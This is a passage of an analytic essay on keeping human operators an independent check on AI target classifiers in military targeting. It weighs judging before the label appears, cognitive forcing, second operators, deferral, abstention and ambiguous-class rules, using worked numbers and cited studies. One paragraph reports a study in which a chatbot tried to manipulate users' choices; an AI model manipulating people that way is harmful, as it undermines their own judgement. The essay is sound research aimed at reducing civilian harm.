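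The result also depends on which human practice the classifier is compared with. An operator working alone from one image is a weak baseline. According to CNA, international forces in Afghanistan began in 2009 to study normal civilian activity and do more of their checking before the moment of attack, which seems to have reduced civilian casualties without making their missions less effective. A reviewer who asks whether the classifier is a feasible precaution should compare it with a practice like that, taking into account that the practice is slower.

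Some critics would object at any error rate. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban those that target people or lack meaningful human control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) and its report on the conference. These are proposals for new law, and they concern weapons that attack without approval. They would cover a system with operator confirmation only if the confirmation were too weak to count as human control, and joint error data would be some of the best evidence of whether it is.

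## Ways to make the operator's check more independent

In the running example, 42 of the 144 uncaught misidentifications come from the classifier's influence on operators. Changing what operators see on the screen, and when they see it, could prevent at most those 42. Nearly all of the other 102 involve ambiguous objects that operators also mistake for targets when they judge alone. Preventing those would require giving operators evidence that the image doesn't contain, or a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on ambiguous objects.

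### Judging before the label appears

The most direct way to reduce the classifier's influence on operators is to have them record an identification before they see its label. An operator looks at the vehicle under the tree without a box around it, records "farm lorry" or "army truck", and only then sees the classifier's label.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could then change them. When the software flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

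The difference came from findings on which radiologists often disagree (73% against 64%). On clearer findings the gap was almost zero. This is encouraging for targeting, because influence is most harmful on ambiguous objects. Influence was also small on findings that need urgent treatment (67% against 65%), so operators may be more careful when lives are at stake. But the researchers made these comparisons only after seeing the main results, and the study was small.

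Judging first made the radiologists less likely to follow the software's advice, whether it was good or bad. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that differed from the software's, although the software was more accurate than they were. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other radiologists to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers; both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image.

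People in another experiment were much less attached to their first answers. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In one of three cases, a fictitious AI system contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But once the first group saw the wrong answer too, only 43.2% were right, which was not significantly different from the 34.2% in the other group when the AI's answer was in front of them. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, also found no significant benefit once both groups had seen the AI's answer.

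In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong answer and 58 gave the right one, so the other 67 must have chosen the remaining option, a "medium" probability of guilt. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. In targeting, an unsure operator would do less harm to civilians than one who adopts the wrong answer, as long as the system treats "unsure" as a rejection.

A system can make the operator's first answer binding, so that no attack goes ahead unless the operator identified the object as military before seeing the label. In the running example, this rule would cut uncaught misidentifications from 144 to 102. But the example also assumes that the box raises acceptance of the 1,800 correct nominations from 80% to 90%, so operators who have to answer without it would approve 180 fewer real targets.

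If operators in service see only objects that the classifier has nominated, they know the label before it appears. To hide it, the system has to mix in objects that the classifier did not nominate. Adding one for each of the 2,090 nominations would double the operators' work. A tester can check whether this works by comparing operators' first answers in service with their answers in the operator-alone condition of a test. If operators accept 50% of the wrong nominations of ambiguous objects in the test but 65% of similar ones in service, they are probably guessing the label.

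### Prompts to stop and think

Judging first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts a quick decision to make people think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs in an experiment with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some judged before seeing the software's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

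When the software was wrong, people without its help picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, and 27% for people who used the forcing designs. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. People who liked and trusted the software more did worse when it was wrong, so operators' satisfaction is a poor guide to which design is safest.

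Other attempts to force people to stop and think have failed or had mixed results. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. A warning at the right moment reduced how often they followed its suggestions from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they did not do detectably better than people who got no warning, though with 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, training people to interrupt their own thinking reduced diagnostic errors among mental health professionals in one trial but not among medical students in another study.

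Forcing can also take a lot of time. A 30-second wait before each of the 2,090 nominations would add more than 17 hours, and Army leaders hoped for a decision every 3.6 seconds. Operators may learn to sit out the wait or type the same reason each time. Identical reasons in the log, or answers given the instant the wait ends, are signs that the design has stopped working.

#### Rival labels and known confusions

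A screen that shows "military truck 55%, covered farm lorry 40%" gives the operator a specific alternative to look for. This takes little time and could help when the picture contains a detail that distinguishes the two. But in other tasks, Shi and colleagues found that people who saw a list of candidate answers still did worse on items the model got wrong. If operators choose a wrong top label as often with the list as without it, the list isn't helping.

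Developers can also tell operators which objects the classifier confuses, for example that 45 of the last 100 covered lorries it nominated were farm vehicles. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

Without such information, people form their own theories. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) observed that readers of breast X-rays came to believe they knew what the software would mark. Readers often said they had expected a mark, and sometimes dismissed it because they had already judged the feature harmless. Some of the dismissed marks were correct.

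Giving operators the classifier's error rate for each class is better than giving them a general warning. When the Israeli image analysts knew only that many of the boxes were wrong, they also marked fewer real targets. Operators who know that the classifier has trouble with covered lorries can be suspicious of lorries without also rejecting tanks. They may still adjust too little, as the soldiers with Reiner's biased detector did.

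Memory of a briefing fades, so Alberdi and colleagues suggested occasionally slipping made-up cases with wrong software output into readers' normal work, though they did not test the idea. In targeting, this would also continuously measure how often operators accept wrong nominations, but the system would have to prevent operators from firing on a made-up case or dismissing a real one as made up.

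Average accuracy may hide the effects of these remedies. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed 2,889 reports from the British trial in which software had made no significant difference on average. It found that the software's marks made readers more likely to notice real cancers but also more likely to call harmless features cancer. A remedy meant to reduce the classifier's influence on the operator could likewise prevent some wrong acceptances and cause as many others, so a tester has to compare acceptance rates for each class of object.

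### Evidence the classifier did not use

None of these designs gives the operator more information about the object. If a wall hides whatever a figure is holding, an operator who answers before seeing the classifier's label is still guessing, and so is one who waits 30 seconds. Even a guess made without seeing the label may well match the classifier's. The operator needs evidence from another angle, sensor, time or source.

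Suppose that, after the operator has looked at the picture, a vehicle is equally likely to be a farm lorry or an army truck. A second drone then films it from the side. If the side view shows military fittings on 90% of such army trucks and appears to show them on 10% of such farm lorries, seeing them raises the probability that the vehicle is military from 50% to 90%, and seeing none lowers it to 10%. In the earlier example, an operator's acceptance of an ambiguous object raised that probability only from 50% to 53%.

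Evidence from a different device may not be new in this sense. A thermal camera may show a warm engine, but army trucks and farm lorries both have one, so the image does not change the odds that the vehicle is military. A tarpaulin can hide a load from both the daylight and thermal cameras. More time may not help either. In Kabul, eight hours of video gave observers more ambiguous acts to interpret but did not show what was in the containers. Before choosing a second source, the tester should ask what it would show if the object were civilian.

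The source also has to be one the classifier has not already used. If the classifier based its label on both the daylight and thermal pictures, an operator who checks the thermal picture and sees what the classifier detected is partly counting the same evidence twice. Calling someone who knows the village avoids this problem, unless that person relies on the same database as everyone else.

A second look requires a second aircraft, more analysts or a delay in which a real target may leave. Logs can help identify when the extra evidence is not improving decisions. If nearly half of the nominations of covered lorries are wrong in tests, but the second look changes only 2% of decisions, either it contains little information or operators are ignoring it.

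### A second operator

A second person is easier to arrange than a second sensor, and helps when the first person has missed something visible. In British breast screening, two people commonly read each X-ray. Alberdi and colleagues cite research in which software helped less than a second reader.

But two people looking at the same picture tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiments on everyday pictures described earlier, two people's errors overlapped more than those of a person and a network. Suppose two operators judge each nomination separately, without seeing the label, and both must accept it before an attack. If their answers within each class were independent, uncaught misidentifications would fall from 102 to 50. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the value assumed earlier for planning a test, uncaught misidentifications fall only to 76. If their answers on real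 targets are equally correlated, approved real targets also fall, from 1,440 to 1,296. The second operator then prevents 26 misidentifications but causes 144 more real targets to be missed.

Showing both operators the classifier's label makes their answers even more alike. In the experiment with veterinary radiologists, agreement corrected for chance was 0.55 among those who saw the software's answers from the start and 0.49 among those who made their own judgments first. The second operator should therefore see neither the classifier's label nor the first operator's answer. If the second operator almost never disagrees with the first on ambiguous objects, the two may be making the same errors or seeing each other's answers.

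In targeting, a second person should have to approve an operator's decision to accept the classifier's label, but not a decision to reject it. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan officials use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. An official needs someone else's final approval to change the system's risk level, but apparently not to agree with it. This makes agreement easier, which may be only one of several reasons why officials disagree with the system just 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

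### Training the classifier on what operators find hard

Developers can also reduce the errors that reach the operator. In the running example, halving the wrong nominations of ambiguous objects lowers uncaught misidentifications from 144 to 74, while halving the wrong nominations of plain objects lowers them only to 142.

A training program normally penalises every mistake of the same kind equally. To reduce the errors that operators fail to catch, developers can weight each civilian training image by the probability that operators would accept a wrong nomination of it. With the acceptance rates in the example, a mistake about a covered lorry would have a weight of 0.70 and one about a bus 0.04, so the lorry mistake would be penalised 17.5 times as heavily. Developers have to measure the weights in tests with operators and repeat the tests after retraining, because the remaining errors may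 be more convincing than the old ones.

Alberdi and colleagues proposed something similar for breast screening in 2005, again without testing it. They suggested making the software more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its average accuracy did not improve. Readers without the software had made 741 errors on cancers, but the software had correctly marked the cancer in only 314 of those cases. Even perfect use of its marks could not have prevented the other 427 errors.

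The possible gain on the 314 would have raised the share of cancers that readers recalled by 10.5 percentage points, but they didn't achieve it in practice either. In targeting, operators can benefit from an improvement in the classifier without noticing it, because a farm lorry that the classifier never nominates is safe whatever they would have thought of it.

This remedy has the same limit as judging first. If the image lacks the detail needed to identify an object, the classifier can reduce wrong nominations only by making fewer nominations of that kind, including correct ones.

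### Deferring and abstaining

A classifier can also leave a decision to a person. In learning to defer, developers train it on examples that include people's answers as well as the truth, so that it learns which cases people judge better than it does. Suppose there are three groups of 100 civilian objects, with these invented numbers of errors:

| | Classifier's errors | Operator's errors | Who decides |
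|---|---|---|---|
| Buses in daylight | 1 | 2 | Classifier |
| People carrying tools, clear picture | 20 | 5 | Operator |
| Figures behind walls | 20 | 50 | Classifier |
| All 300 objects | 41 | 57 | 26 errors with deferral |

Deferral produces fewer errors than the classifier or the operator alone, because each group goes to whichever is better at judging it. Confirmation, in which an attack requires the classifier to nominate a target and the operator to accept it, protects these civilians even better. If the two make independent errors within each group, only about 11 of the 300 are misidentified without the operator catching the error.

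Deferral removes one of the two checks, which can be dangerous. Suppose developers make the classifier defer whenever it is unsure, and it passes all 1,000 ambiguous civilian objects in the running example to operators. The operators would mistake 500 of them for targets, compared with the 140 that now get past both checks. A simple rule based on low confidence might cause this, but a proper learning-to-defer program would not, because the classifier's error rate on ambiguous objects is lower than the operators'.

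It is safer for the classifier to abstain, either by making no nomination or by marking the object "cannot tell" and blocking an attack until someone finds more evidence. How many real targets this loses depends on how well the classifier can tell its correct nominations from its wrong ones. Suppose 600 of the 1,800 correct nominations are of real targets that look like ambiguous civilian objects. If the classifier's confidence doesn't help separate these from the 200 civilian objects it nominated, abstaining on half of these 800 nominations prevents 70 uncaught misidentifications but also loses 270 real targets that operators would have approved.

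Abstention may also make people trust the remaining answers more. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment to measure such effects. Participants first make six financial decisions, for which the software offers either advice or the message "No advice available". They then make two more, in which the researchers measure how readily they accept the software's advice. A similar test with operators would show whether a classifier that sometimes abstains makes them less careful with the nominations it does make.

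Developers should not count on operators to abstain when an object is ambiguous. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people answered difficult questions about films. Those without AI suspended judgement about 36% of the time, while those who could ask an AI tool almost never suspended judgement. An operator who sees the classifier's label may be similarly reluctant to answer "cannot tell" about a blurred figure.

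### No attack on ambiguous classes without new information

A commander can set a fixed rule for when to abstain, so that neither the classifier nor the operator makes that decision. The rule lists the classes for which operators accepted many wrong nominations in tests, such as covered lorries, people carrying long objects and figures behind cover. If a nominated object looks like one of these, nobody may attack it until someone attaches new evidence for the identification from an approved source.

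The downside depends mainly on how often new evidence is available. The table uses the 600 ambiguous-looking targets from above, 90% of which operators approve. It assumes that the new evidence supports a military identification for 90% of real targets and 10% of civilian objects, that its errors are unrelated to the operators' errors, and that operators follow it.

| | Uncaught misidentifications | Real targets approved |
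|---|---|---|
| No rule | 144 | 1,620 |
| Rule, new evidence never available | 4 | 1,080 |
| Rule, available for half of the objects | 11 | 1,323 |
| Rule, available for all of them | 18 | 1,566 |

The rule prevents 126 misidentifications and causes 54 missed targets when evidence is always available. When none is available, it prevents 140 misidentifications but causes 540 missed targets. A force with a second aircraft overhead would therefore miss far fewer targets under the rule than a force without one. Some missed targets are people about to shoot at someone, so the rule would need an exception for immediate self-defence, which could let some misidentifications through.

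An armed group that learns of the rule has a reason to travel in covered lorries. That would make the rule more burdensome, and if commanders then dropped it, farmers could be in greater danger. Operators under pressure may also evade the rule. It is no longer working if they file a larger share of nominations as "plain" after it takes effect, or if the "new evidence" is just the next frame of the same video.

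### The record of human-machine teams

Research on other tasks gives little reason to expect that a person and a machine will correct each other without such measures. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) write that experiments typically fail to find complementarity, citing a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). Even so, operator confirmation can prevent many attacks on civilians when the team falls short of complementarity, as in the example with 2,000 real targets.

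Byun and Wilder offer one explanation for the failures. A person who knew exactly how an AI's answers related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Usually people don't know this, and have to choose a way of using the AI that will not leave them worse off if it is poorer than they think. In their basic model, where the task is to estimate a number, some such way exists only if

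γ < δ × v.

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's answers and the truth, and v is the share of variation in the person's answers due to error. If δ is 0.5 and v is 0.2, γ has to be below 0.1 to guarantee a benefit. A more skilled person has a smaller v, so shared errors more easily eliminate the guaranteed benefit. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, some benefit is guaranteed as long as the AI's answers are known to be positively related to the truth.

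The errors in people's forecasts were positively correlated with those of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, at 0.963 on questions about future events and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments. There are two reasons to be cautious about the first figure. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, and if the scale runs from 0 to 1, answering 50% every time would have given an error of at most 0.25. Forecasters also share errors when something unlikely happens that neither could have foreseen, much as two observers do when an image lacks the information they need.

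Byun and Wilder tried to make the models' errors less like people's by instructing the models, for example, to predict and correct human errors, argue against the obvious answer, or rely on different information. The correlation between the models' errors and people's became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and task. Telling a model to correct human errors on the questions about future events raised the correlation to 0.995, and telling it to use different information left it at 0.967. Telling a model to reason differently evidently does not work as well as giving it different evidence.

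The one success came from contrarian instructions on the social science experiments, where the correlation fell to −0.338. The model's own forecasts became worse, with their average squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But combining them with the human forecasts reduced the error to 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 when the model had ordinary instructions and 0.00524 for the human forecasts alone, after statistical adjustment. The gain is small and comes from forecasts, not images, but it shows that a less accurate model can improve the combined result more. A developer who compared classifiers only by their own accuracy would miss this.
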